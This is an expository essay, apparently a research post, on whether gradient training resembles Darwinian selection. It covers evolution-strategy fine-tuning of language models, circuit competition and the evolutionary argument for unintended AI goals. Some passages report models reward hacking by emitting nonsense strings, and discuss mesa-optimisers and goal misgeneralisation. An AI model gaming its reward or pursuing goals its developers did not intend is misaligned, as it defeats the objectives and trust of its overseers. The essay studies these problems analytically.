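Many researchers associate flat minima with good performance on new data. Kucharavy and colleagues trained networks on eight of the ten digits and then introduced the other two. Networks in flatter minima did better on corrupted images and on the original eight digits, but they were no better at the new digits and didn't learn them faster. Kucharavy and colleagues suggest that flatness reflects redundancy: a network uses several features to recognise a digit and can still recognise it if one is missing. Biologists explain flat fitness peaks in a similar way, as tolerance of mutations.

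This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate flatness. The flattest network also used smaller mini-batches and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy directly. An unfamiliar digit is also a harder test than new pictures of familiar digits, which are what researchers usually mean by new data.

The inference also doesn't follow from the theorem. Survival of the flattest occurs at high mutation rates, but the theorem assumes that mutations are rare and tiny. Under that assumption, the best mutant goes downhill whether the minimum ahead is flat or sharp. *Direct From Darwin* nevertheless praises the paper for contributing to evolutionary theory. It objects that the algorithm searches equally in all directions and so can't reproduce methods that use a preconditioner.

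### Scores on language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used an evolution strategy to fine-tune every parameter of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Researchers had long doubted that the method could handle billions of parameters. Qiu, Gan and colleagues used only 30 copies per step, whereas OpenAI's version used about 10,000 on networks that were tiny by current standards. Their main test was Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. For the same number of training evaluations, the evolution strategy improved accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points across seven models, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO.

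Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same evolution strategy with a different implementation of GRPO and found that GRPO usually did slightly better. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found that the two methods did about equally well on a newer model. The table gives accuracy on Countdown, using the better GRPO result where there was more than one.

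| Comparison | Model | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 78.6% | 74.5% |

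On the two models tested twice, GRPO's score changes much more between experiments than the evolution strategy's. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how well GRPO works when set up properly. Across all tasks and models, the scores give little reason to think either method is limited to much worse solutions than the other.

Populations can also be very large. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, used up to 1,048,576 copies per step to train a language model from scratch. The model was a recurrent network that used only whole numbers. It needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of test text, where lower is better, compared with 3.58 for a transformer, the usual design for language models, trained by backpropagation. The result shows that evolution strategies can train a kind of network that is awkward for backpropagation. Because the two models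 had different designs, it doesn't show that evolution strategies would train the same network better than backpropagation does.

### How far the weights move

Models can score similarly even when training has changed their parameters very differently. Hoy and colleagues trained one model on four tasks in succession, using either an evolution strategy or GRPO, a gradient-based method, and measured the straight-line distance between its parameters before and after. After the first task, the evolution strategy had moved them by 87.3 and GRPO by 1.0. After the fourth, the distances were 173.0 and 1.8. The changes made by the two methods were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of around 0.0001.

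Nearly all of the extra distance is a random walk along directions that hardly affect the reward, like the wandering of *a* − *b* in nostalgebraist's example. If no direction affected the reward at all, the expected squared distance would be

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta_T-\theta_0\rVert^2 = \frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}$$

where *T* is the number of steps and *d* the number of parameters. In this experiment α was 0.00075, *N* was 30, *d* was about 4 billion, and each task took 100 steps. The formula predicts a distance of 86.6 after one task and 173.2 after four, almost exactly what they measured.

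Learning accounts for only a tiny part of the movement. A larger population would reduce the random part, but the formula implies that shrinking it to the length of GRPO's whole update would take about 225,000 copies per step. *Hyper-ES* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which the parameters can drift a long way with little progress in the best direction, and proposes restricting the search to a small space built from known descent directions.

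Sarkar and colleagues prove that in high dimensions an evolution strategy's update converges to the true gradient if σ shrinks faster than 1/√*d*. With 4 billion parameters, 1/√*d* is about 0.000016, but Hoy and colleagues used a σ of 0.0015, so there is no reason to assume that the fine-tuning experiments are close to the limit.

The two trained networks were nevertheless closely related. Hoy and colleagues mixed their parameters in different proportions and found no sharp drop in accuracy anywhere along the line between them. The networks therefore lay in the same valley of the loss surface, although the evolution strategy had moved a long way across its nearly level floor.

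Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found that the evolution strategy moved parameters 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did in four other models. When they undid all the smaller changes, returning most of the changed parameters to their original values, accuracy on the trained task stayed broadly the same. The useful changes also differed from GRPO's, rather than being the same changes with noise added. In the two models they examined, the evolution strategy's largest changes were mainly in the parts that rescale signals and route information inside the network, while GRPO's were in the parts that read or produce tokens.

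### Forgetting and reward hacking

A direction that doesn't matter for the training task may still matter for other tasks. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. With the evolution strategy, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. They attribute the decline to the size and spread of the evolution strategy's weight changes, which after 500 steps were about a thousand times as large as GRPO's.

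Results from the four-task experiment by Hoy and colleagues are more mixed. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. But on a test of following instructions, scores rose 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 with GRPO. Training for 300 steps per task damaged earlier skills much more than training for 100.

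Ba and colleagues found little general forgetting despite the large movements, and suspect that the earlier model had overfitted its small training set of 200 examples. They may be right, but the experiments also differ in models, tasks and length, so the cause remains uncertain. The results show that distance alone is a poor measure of damage. A random walk may be harmless at first and become harmful if it goes far enough.

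The methods also differ in how varied a model's answers are after training. On one 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO raised the average chance that a single answer was right from 44.1% to 47.1%, but lowered the chance that at least one of 32 answers was right from 78.6% to 77.0%. The evolution strategy raised both, to 45.9% and 80.4%. Ba and colleagues found the same general pattern on other models, which suggests that GRPO concentrates a model on fewer ways of solving a problem.

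There is less evidence on reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designers wanted. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for matching the length of the shortest correct answer, without checking whether the model's answer was correct. When there was little or no penalty for departing from the original model, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. Models trained with the evolution strategy had no such penalty and didn't do this in any run, although their rewards were at least as high.

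They hypothesize that a hack is hard for an evolution strategy to find because it works only at precise parameter values, so most of the surrounding copies would score badly. The same mechanism favours flat minima. If a hack worked over a wide range of parameters, averaging over the copies would give no protection against it. The experiment covers only one model and one task, with four runs per setting.

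These differences are also hard to attribute to mutation itself. GRPO explores by sampling different words from one network, while the evolution strategy explores by changing the network. GRPO also limits how much each update can change the probability of an answer. A cleaner test would keep the reward and the exploration fixed and change only the method of finding the step's direction. The noisy-gradient experiment by Zhang and colleagues came much closer to this, and its two learning curves were almost the same.

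## Does gradient training meet the definition of Darwinian selection?

An ordinary training run doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions, because it has only one network, and nothing in the run leaves more offspring than a rival. Some broader definitions of selection include it because they don't require reproduction. The best candidates for a Darwinian population are the circuits inside the network, which are groups of parameters that together do a particular job. These circuits compete with one another but don't reproduce.

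### One network and no rivals

Lewontin's first condition is that the individuals in a population differ. A training run has one list of parameters at any moment. Large runs often keep copies of the network on many chips, but the copies are identical because they all take the same step. Each chip computes a gradient on its share of the mini-batch, and the program averages the gradients to get the step for every copy.

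The second condition is that different types survive and reproduce at different rates. Gradient training does not meet this condition if each updated network counts as the offspring of the one before it, because every network then has exactly one offspring and is replaced immediately, whether its loss is high or low.

Heredity looks easier to satisfy, since a network barely changes in one step. Whether this counts as inheritance depends on what reproduction is. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) describes reproduction as the production of a new individual, caused mainly by particular earlier individuals of the same kind, and contrasts it with the growth of one individual. A gradient step overwrites the weights of an existing network, which looks more like growth.

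Biologists also have trouble distinguishing reproduction from growth. A grove of quaking aspen can look like hundreds of trees but have a single root system, and biologists disagree over whether a new trunk is an offspring or more of the same plant. The ecologist Daniel Janzen argued that dandelions grown from asexual seeds are scattered parts of one very large individual. But these disputes are over how to count many plants that are alive at the same time, and a training run has only one network whichever side is right.

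Godfrey-Smith allows that Darwinian evolution can act on variation already directed towards improvement, but adds that selection may then explain less of the result. This weakens another common objection, that SGD's variation isn't blind because the program computes each change from the loss. In SGD, selection would explain none of the result, because the gradient supplies the whole direction and the program keeps every step, including those that turn out to raise the loss. SGD fails the definition because it doesn't select among variants, and it would still fail if its steps were random.

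### The Price equation for a population of one

The Price equation makes the same point with numbers. Take the straight line from the first section, which predicted fuel economy from weight. One step on two cars moved *w* from 0 to 1.2. The population has a single member, whose share is 1 before the step and 1 after it, so its relative fitness is 1. A covariance needs at least two different values, so here it is zero:

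$$\Delta\theta = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(w,\theta)}_{=\,0} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta\theta)}_{=\,\Delta\theta} = -\eta\,\nabla L_B(\theta)$$

(The *w* in this equation is fitness, not the slope of the line.) The whole step of 1.2 falls in the transmission term.

Mutating a single network gives the opposite result, if we count the parent and the mutant as a population of two. Suppose the parent has *x* = 1, the loss is *x*²/2, mutations of +0.01 and −0.01 are equally likely, and the program keeps a mutant only if its loss is no higher than the parent's. If the mutant has *x* = 0.99, the pair's average is 0.995, and replacing the parent with the mutant lowers it to 0.99. If the mutant has *x* = 1.01, the average is 1.005, and discarding the mutant lowers it to 1. Selection lowers the average by 0.005 in both cases. Mutation lowers it by 0.005 in the first case and raises it by 0.005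 in the second, so its average effect is zero.

So under the Price equation, all the systematic progress in neuroevolution comes from selection, while all of it in SGD comes from transmission, even though Whitelam and colleagues proved that the two methods can follow the same path on average. Frank places the gradient in the "force" term, which came from the selection term, but only after replacing the covariance with a matrix that doesn't come from a population.

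### Persistence in place of reproduction

Some theorists want a definition of selection that covers things like ecosystems, which adapt without obviously having offspring. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* replaces reproduction with persistence. A system qualifies if its features vary randomly over time, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the states just before it. Such a system leaves short-lived states quickly, so it is usually in a long-lasting one.

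The paper's main example is a combination lock with 23 wheels, each showing a letter. At one guess per second, finding a particular phrase by spinning all the wheels at random would take about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stops once it shows the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes. There is only one lock, and it never reproduces. The paper accepts that this process isn't evolution by natural selection in Lewontin's sense, and treats natural selection as one of several kinds of cumulative selection.

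The paper claims that SGD qualifies as Darwinian selection because the gradient is large when the loss is far from its minimum and small when it is close, so good parameters change more slowly than bad ones. It concedes that the gradient biases the variation but argues that including biased searches in the definition does little harm. It also presents the application to neural networks mainly as a way to stimulate ideas.

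However, SGD's progress depends mainly on the direction of its steps and very little on persistence, which is what makes the lock work. Suppose every step keeps its size but a coin toss decides its direction. With one parameter, a loss of *x*²/2 and a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary gradient descent brings *x* a hundred times closer to the minimum in 44 steps. The coin-tossing version also gets there, because its steps shrink as it approaches the minimum, but a typical run needs about 900. With a learning rate of 0.001, gradient descent needs about 4,600 steps and the coin-tossing version about 9 million.

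Another argument for including SGD is that natural selection is "substrate-neutral", as Boudry and Friederich put it, noting that Darwin himself applied it to languages. Consisting of numbers therefore doesn't by itself disqualify neural networks. But even if the individuals can be made of anything, selection still requires several of them.

### Paradigm and marginal cases

Lewontin's conditions classify a population as either Darwinian or not, but real populations can meet them to different degrees. Godfrey-Smith therefore distinguishes paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution from marginal ones, and places populations along several dimensions. The marginal cases Boudry and Friederich list include computer viruses, most of which copy themselves but don't mutate, and empires, which grow at different rates because they differ in strength but have no clear moments of reproduction.

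The table shows where SGD falls on the main dimensions. The competition row follows *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022), which develops Godfrey-Smith's claim that competition to reproduce is a core attribute of paradigm populations. Boudry and Friederich emphasise the dimension in the last row.

| Dimension | Paradigm case | SGD on one network |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Abundant | None at any one moment |
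| Fidelity of inheritance | High but not perfect | Very high, if each step counts as a generation |
| Fitness landscape | Fairly smooth | Usually smooth enough to follow a gradient |
| Source of differences in success | Mostly the individual's own features | No differences in success |
| Competition to reproduce | Strong | None |
| Specialised reproductive parts | Present, as in animals with eggs and sperm | None |
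| Direction of variation | Blind | Computed from the loss |

SGD scores high on fidelity and smoothness, which help any process that improves by small steps, but zero on variation and competition. A review of *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* quotes the book's definition of a Darwinian population as a collection of things that can undergo evolution by natural selection. One network isn't a collection, so it falls outside the space entirely, whereas a low score on one dimension would only have made SGD a marginal case, like the viruses.

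Population-based training does fit the definition, because it involves many networks and altered copies of them. The engineers' involvement doesn't rule it out, since Godfrey-Smith sees no theoretically important line between natural and artificial selection. But it would be further from the paradigm case than a population of bacteria, because gradients direct most of the change within each network.

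### Earlier disputes over learning as selection

Psychologists and neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether learning in brains meets the definition of Darwinian selection. Skinner (1984), in *Selection by consequences*, called operant conditioning "a second kind of selection by consequences", because an animal repeats a behavior more often when a reward follows it. Skinner thought that this kind of selection occurs only in living things and in machines that living things make, which allows for it to occur in reinforcement learning.

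The parallel has a precise form. Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012), in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, describe work by Yonatan Loewenstein on a rule that changes connections between neurons according to the covariance between reward and neural activity. Under this rule, the probability *p*_i of choosing action *i* changes as

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = \eta\,p_i\,\big(R_i - \bar R\big)$$

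where *R*_i is the average reward for that action and *R̄* the average over all actions. Biologists call this the replicator equation, and use it with types in place of actions and fitness in place of reward. Suppose an action has a probability of 0.2 and earns 1, while everything else earns 0. The average reward is 0.2, so the action's probability grows at a rate of 0.16η. It grows at the expense of the others, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

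The usual algorithms for reinforcement learning on language models weight each attempt by its reward minus the average reward. The update therefore estimates the covariance between an attempt's reward and the parameter change that would make that attempt more likely. In Price's broad sense, this is selection among attempts.

A rewarded answer doesn't reproduce in Godfrey-Smith's sense, even though more answers like it appear later. Reproduction, as he describes it, requires particular parents. All the attempts feed into one update, which also affects answers to unrelated questions, so a later answer isn't copied from an earlier one and has no particular parents.

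The sharpest dispute concerned a theory that the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman called neural Darwinism. Edelman's 1987 book proposed that development creates a large repertoire of neuronal groups, which are tightly connected clusters of neurons. Experience then strengthens the groups that respond well to a stimulus and weakens others. Francis Crick, by then a neuroscientist, said he found no worthwhile analogy with natural selection in this and suggested calling it "group formation". The evolutionary biologist Richard Michod disagreed. He thought a group's probability of responding could take the place of reproductive success.

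Fernando and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating two meanings of selection. Price's meaning is extremely broad. He told a friend that his equation applied to choosing a radio station by turning a dial. Edelman's neuronal groups fit this meaning because some become more influential than others, depending on their properties. The narrower meaning comes from the biologist John Maynard Smith, who required units that multiply, pass on their type, and sometimes vary as they do so. Fire multiplies without passing on a type, so it doesn't accumulate adaptations. Neuronal groups don't multiply, so Fernando and colleagues conclude that neural Darwinism is a misnomer.

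This diagnosis seems right, and it applies just as well to neural networks. Crick had also pointed out that almost any theory of neural networks could be called a theory of "synaptic selection", since in all of them some connections strengthen and others weaken. If the word is that broad, calling SGD selection adds nothing to what we already know.

*Breeding novel solutions in the brain* adds that Edelman's process, as first described, had only one round of variation and selection, whereas evolution repeatedly generates new variants and selects among them. *Novelty and imitation within the brain* places neural Darwinism halfway between hill-climbing, the repeated improvement of one candidate, and a true evolutionary search. SGD has many rounds but is still on the hill-climbing side because it lacks replication.

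Fernando and colleagues think a missing replicator matters even if the search works without one. A protein of 100 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, too many to test. Repeated copying, mutation and selection make such searches manageable. In simulations of RNA, 10,000 molecules evolving for about 100 generations are typically enough to find a target. Copying also protects against harmful mutations, because the unmutated parent survives while its mutant offspring are tested. SGD lacks this protection because each step overwrites the previous parameters.

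Gradient training also searches enormous spaces, and it now produces systems that prove theorems and write most of the code at leading laboratories. This makes it hard to defend, as a general rule, the claim by Fernando and colleagues that replicators are the most powerful mechanism for searching a large, mostly unexplored space. The claim may hold where there is no gradient to follow, as with many molecules.

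### Adaptation without natural selection

Buckley, Lewens and colleagues (2024) argue in *Natural Induction* that selection is not the only process that can produce things that look designed when no designer has fitted the parts together. If they are right, people who infer that training must be a form of selection because its products look designed need some further reason to think so.

Their example is a physical network whose connections are springy but soft enough to give way slightly under stress. After each occasional shake, the network settles into a new arrangement in which the forces are locally balanced. While it stays there, the strained connections slowly yield, which makes that arrangement and similar ones easier to reach next time. After many shakes, the network settles into arrangements with exceptionally low energy, including some with lower energy than those it reached at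 first. The repeated shaking and settling explores possible solutions, and the gradual changes in the connections store what those solutions have in common.

The networks do not reproduce, and nothing outside them scores their arrangements. Watson, Levin and Lewens (2025), in *Evolution by natural induction*, compare how the connections yield to associative learning in neural networks and apply the idea to biological evolution. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, look for adaptation in matter more generally. They argue that particles driven by an external energy source tend towards states that formed by absorbing and dissipating that energy unusually reliably. They make this argument without first defining where one replicator ends and another begins.

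We don't yet know how much of living nature these mechanisms explain, but one working example is enough for the argument about training. Buckley and colleagues regard artificial neural networks as such an example, because gradient methods involve no variation and selection among synapses, neurons or whole networks. They don't regard this example as a rival to Darwin's explanation of life, since engineers had to design the machinery, and the springy network matters to them because it needs no engineer.

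*An evolutionary process without variation and selection* (2024) likewise separates cumulative adaptation from natural selection. It also observes that the results of an optimisation algorithm count as adaptive only because they benefit us, not the algorithm. Organisms differ in this respect, since a bird's wing helps the bird leave offspring. A lower loss doesn't benefit the network, which would have continued to the next training step anyway.

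### Checkpoints and gradients as populations

A Darwinian account of training has to identify a population within it. One candidate is the series of checkpoints, the copies of the parameters that engineers save during training. Frank treats an optimiser's past parameters as a kind of population spread over time, because methods such as Adam combine gradients from many earlier steps.

The checkpoints differ from one another, but they are stages of a single model, and later ones replace earlier ones whether or not they are better. Selection does occur if engineers test several checkpoints and release the best. This is only culling, which Godfrey-Smith considers part of evolution by natural selection but not enough for it. If the engineers also made several altered copies of the best checkpoint and repeated the process, they would have a breeding programme, with SGD as the source of variation.

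Frank also describes the gradients from the examples in a mini-batch as a "quasi-population". In the fuel-economy example, the slopes for *w* and *b* were −120 and −40 on one car and −120 and −30 on the other. The program averaged them to get −120 and −35. It gave each car equal weight, so neither gradient displaced the other, and the Price covariance is again zero. The gradients also have no descendants, because the program discards them and computes new ones from different examples at the next step.

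An evolution strategy is more like selection than stochastic gradient descent is, because it weights each perturbation by its reward. With the average reward subtracted, its gradient estimate is a covariance between reward and perturbation. But none of its "pseudo-offspring" survives to reproduce.

### Competition among circuits

Circuits are a better candidate, because a network contains many at once and they last for many steps. In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that could learn the task about as well by itself. To find such subnetworks, they trained a network, removed its smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values and trained again. On small image-recognition networks, subnetworks with less than a fifth of the original weights often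 matched the full network. These subnetworks did worse when they started from new random values.

The winning subnetwork in the experiment still has to be trained, and the researchers removed the other weights themselves. In larger networks, later work usually had to reset the weights to their values from early in training instead of their starting values, so the first steps had already changed the weights in an important way. The experiment therefore doesn't show, as some readers conclude, that training mostly picks out a lucky subnetwork that was there from the start. If training did work that way, it would resemble the process in Edelman's theory, with a ready-made repertoire and one round of selection. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* would call it a sieve, which filters a fixed collection and creates nothing new, and wouldn't count it even as cumulative selection.

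There is better evidence of competition in grokking, where a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. They found that the trained network turns the numbers into sines and cosines and combines them using trigonometry. The circuit that does this grew gradually, well before the network suddenly improved on new examples. The network improved while it was losing the weights it had used for memorising.

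A small calculation shows how two circuits can compete like this. Suppose each circuit passes a signal through two equal weights in a row, and call the product of the weights its strength, *s*. The circuits' outputs add up, and the right total is 1. Circuit *i* produces *c*_i units of output per unit of strength, *e* is the remaining error, and the loss is *e*²/2. Engineers often add weight decay, which steadily shrinks every weight, here at a rate λ. With very small steps, gradient descent gives

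$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = 2\,s_i\,(c_i\,e - \lambda)$$

The factor *s*_i appears on the right because the slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so strong circuits grow faster. The equation has the same form as one for species that eat the same food. The error corresponds to the food, *c* to how well a species lives on it, and λ to the death rate. Each circuit reduces the error that the other needs to grow.

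Suppose a memorising circuit starts with a strength of 0.1 and produces 0.5 units of output per unit of strength, while a rule-based circuit starts at 0.0001 and produces 1. Without weight decay, the error reaches zero while the memorising circuit is supplying 96% of the output, and both circuits then stop changing. With a small decay rate λ, the memorising circuit shrinks whenever the error is below 2λ, but the rule-based circuit grows whenever the error is above λ. The rule-based circuit therefore slowly replaces the memorising one, in a pattern that roughly resembles grokking. If λ is 0.001, the first phase takes about ten units of time, and the rule-based circuit then needs more than a thousand to become ten times stronger.

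Real networks are more complicated, but some experiments support the same picture. Vikrant Varma and colleagues (2023) argued that the rule-based circuit comes to dominate because it produces the same output with smaller weights. A memorising circuit needs more weight for each extra example, so it should have the advantage when there are few examples. They predicted that a network that had learned the rule would go back to memorising if trained further on a small enough dataset, and it did. In a parity task, William Merrill and colleagues (2023) found that a dense subnetwork dominated before test accuracy improved and a sparse one dominated afterwards.

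Circuits vary, their success depends on what they do, and one can displace another. Their fitness is even frequency-dependent in a sense, because the error left for each to reduce depends on the other circuits. But circuits don't reproduce. Making a circuit ten times stronger doesn't create a second one. Fernando and colleagues discuss Paul Adams's proposal that a synapse has replicated when it doubles in strength, but they point out that in evolution the two copies normally separate. Separate copies can change independently, so one can keep the old function while the other acquires a new one.

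Circuits are therefore marginal on Godfrey-Smith's scheme in the same way as the empires, which grow and shrink without clearly reproducing. They are the strongest case for calling anything in gradient training Darwinian, but that case rests on competition and differential growth and does not show that new types arise by copying with errors.

### Can a circuit be selfish?

A circuit would be selfish, like the gene variant that spread while harming its carriers, if it grew while making the network's loss worse. Plain gradient descent with small steps rules this out. If we divide the parameters into circuits that don't overlap, the change in the loss over one step is approximately

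$$\Delta L \approx -\eta \sum_k \lVert \nabla_k L \rVert^2$$

where ∇_k *L* contains the slopes for the parameters in circuit *k*. A square can't be negative, so each circuit's own change either lowers the loss or leaves it alone. A circuit therefore has no counterpart to the selfish gene's extra route into the next generation.

In grokking, the rule-based circuit displaces a competing circuit without harming the network as a whole. Weight decay amounts to adding a penalty for large weights to the loss. In the calculation above, this penalty falls from about 2λ to λ as the rule-based circuit takes over, so the displacement lowers the sum of the loss and the penalty.

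Larger steps weaken the guarantee. Suppose the outputs of two circuits should add up to 1, both start at 0, and the loss is half the squared error. With a learning rate of 1.2, updating either circuit alone would move its output to 1.2 and cut the loss from 0.5 to 0.02. Updating both brings the total to 2.4 and raises the loss to 0.98. This is a failure of coordination rather than selfishness, because neither circuit gains an advantage and the next step pushes both outputs back down.

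With mini-batches, a circuit can also grow because it improves performance on the current examples, even though it worsens performance on the rest. This effect is small and averages out over many steps, so a circuit can't keep growing this way for long unless the training data themselves are unrepresentative.

John Wentworth's 2020 essay *Demons in Imperfect Search* suggests, more worryingly, that an imperfect search can give rise to structures that exploit its imperfections and keep it away from better solutions. In the essay's central story, a ball rolls down a surface with very many dimensions. A bump separates the ball from much lower ground nearby, and the bump grows into a wall as the ball rolls on.

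Something like this can happen in the calculation without weight decay, where the memorising circuit uses up the error before the rule-based one can grow, so the network never finds the better method. The training loss goes to zero either way, but performance on new data may be worse. However, the memorising circuit blocks the other only because it grows first, and nothing has shaped it to keep rivals out.

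Walls would be an adaptation only if training favoured circuits because they build walls. But gradient descent follows only the local slope, so it doesn't reinforce a circuit for making the surface steeper some distance away. SGD's noise may even work against such structures, since Zhu, Wu and colleagues found that it helps networks escape from sharp minima. Wentworth is right to warn that gradient descent can get stuck, but the story alone gives little reason to expect circuits that specialise in trapping it.

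The possibility that a circuit could preserve itself while reducing reward is hardest to dismiss in reinforcement learning, because the network's own behaviour determines which attempts it learns from. Suppose one kind of answer would earn twice the usual reward but has a probability of only 0.001. It will be missing from a batch of 100 attempts about 90% of the time, and the algorithm can't reinforce an answer that never appears. A circuit that made such answers even rarer could keep itself from being replaced, but the network would earn less reward than it otherwise would have. Even then, the circuit would first have to develop because it helped increase reward, or as a side effect of something else that did, and it would not make any copies of itself.

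## Does human evolution show that training will produce unintended goals?

Human evolution shows that a process which shapes minds only by their results can produce minds that want something other than those results. It doesn't show how likely this is in AI training, because it is a single case and differs from training in several ways. Experiments on trained models are now better evidence. They suggest that unintended goals are a real problem, though often for reasons that have no parallel in evolution.

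### The argument and its history

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection favoured our ancestors' traits only so far as they led to reproductive success.
2. Humans came to want many other things, and often choose them over having children.
3. Gradient training also shapes a system by its results, without regard to what the system wants.
4. So a trained system may want something other than what its training rewarded.

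A system has a goal here, whether or not it has feelings, if it steers towards some outcome from many different starting points, as a chess program steers towards checkmate. Contraception is the usual example from human evolution. Sexual desire led our ancestors to have children, so selection favoured it, but people can now satisfy the desire without having any.

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors restated the argument in machine-learning terms in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They pointed out that training, which is a search for good parameters, might produce a network that itself searches for actions that serve some goal. They called such a network a mesa-optimiser, and gave humans as an example produced by evolution. A mesa-optimiser's goal need not match the objective it was trained on.

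They also explained why the two might differ. A baby that cared only about its genetic fitness would have to work out how a stubbed toe might affect its chances of having children decades later. A baby that dislikes pain will protect its toes with much less thought. Training may favour similar shortcuts because they are easier to find and quicker to use.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a much stronger conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a powerful AI's goals would almost certainly be strange to us, since many different goals fit the same training and nobody controls which of them results. In one of their examples, an observer who knew only that selection favoured finding energy-rich food would hardly have predicted that people would one day buy sweeteners with no energy in them.

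The human case supports Hubinger's "may" much better than it supports "almost certainly", because one example proves that something can happen but provides little evidence of how often it does.

The argument from human evolution requires of training only that systems with different goals can earn the same score. Reproduction matters only in the human example. Unlike the argument that competition will make AIs selfish, this one doesn't need rival AIs, so SGD's lack of a population is no objection to it.

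Trained programs can acquire unintended goals. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, cite a well-known experiment in which a program played a video game and earned a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. This is called goal misgeneralisation, which happens when a program in a new situation pursues something that only coincided with the objective during training.

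A small calculation shows how gradient descent can produce it. Suppose a program decides which way to run from two cues, the position of the coin and the general layout of the level, which always points right and is twice as strong. Its output is

$$y = a\,c + 2b$$

where *c* is +1 if the coin is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and a positive *y* means running right. In training the coin is always on the right and the correct output is 1. Starting from zero, each step changes *b* twice as much as *a*, because its cue is twice as strong, and training ends at *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.4. The loss is now zero. But if someone moves the coin to the left, the output is −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6, and the program runs away from the coin. Nothing in this calculation mutates, reproduces or competes.

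### Is training like evolution or like growing up?

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that the analogy compares the wrong things. Selection acts on genomes, which specify a brain that learns and a system of rewards such as pleasure and pain. A genome doesn't contain a person's wants, which come from a lifetime of learning. SGD, by contrast, adjusts the network that acts. Pope was mainly attacking a different inference from evolution, about sudden jumps in capability.

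The human genome is too small to list the strengths of the brain's connections. It has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, or about 17,000 for every bit. The table compares the two readings.

| Human case | Hubinger's reading | Pope's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution of the genome | Gradient training | The developers' choice of design, data and rewards |
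| Learning during a lifetime | The trained network's own search for good actions | Gradient training |
| An adult's wants | The goal of that search | The goals of the trained network |

Pope reads the human evidence as less alarming. A child who eats ice cream gets a burst of reward and comes to like ice cream, so learning produces a liking for what the brain rewarded. The mismatch with genetic fitness came from selection, which had already built a reward system that responds to sugar and couldn't revise it quickly when the food supply changed. Developers, by contrast, can revise an AI's rewards whenever they like.

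Defenders of the argument can revive it by supposing that an engineer designed the human reward system 100,000 years ago, with pain to prevent injuries and a sweet tooth to encourage eating fruit. The engineer would still not have expected much of what humans do today. Some care deeply about horoscopes, and others take drugs to suppress the hunger that the engineer gave them.

This is a good reply, but its evidence comes from human learning rather than human evolution. Human learning gives a much larger sample, since billions of people have learned from roughly the same built-in rewards. Most of them care about food, friends and family, as the engineer might have expected, and also about some things that no one would have guessed. That is a reason to expect some surprising goals from training, but little reason to expect entirely alien ones.

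Neither reading fits exactly, since a language model learns its behaviour during training, as a child does, but starts with random parameters instead of an evolved brain. Pope's reading seems closer on the question of goals, because both a child's learning and SGD change the system that acts.

### More feedback and better supervision

SGD also gets far more feedback per step than selection does. In Sourbut's simplified model of selection, each generation provides at most one bit of information, which is whether the clone or the mutant survives. A pretraining step on a million tokens checks about a million predictions, and backpropagation uses the errors to calculate how the loss changes with each parameter. One might therefore expect SGD to fit a system to its objective much more closely than evolution could.

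This is true of pretraining, but less so of reinforcement learning, where a model may work for hours and receive a single score. More feedback also doesn't help if it is all of the same kind. In the coin calculation, a billion more levels with the coin on the right would not change *a* or *b*. To change them, the training data must include cases in which the two goals lead to different actions.

Developers can add such cases, which evolution could not do. If some levels have the coin on the left, with a correct output of −1, the only solution that fits all the levels is *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so the program follows the coin. Even a few such levels are eventually enough, but if they make up 1% of the data, this correction is roughly 150 times slower than the original learning.

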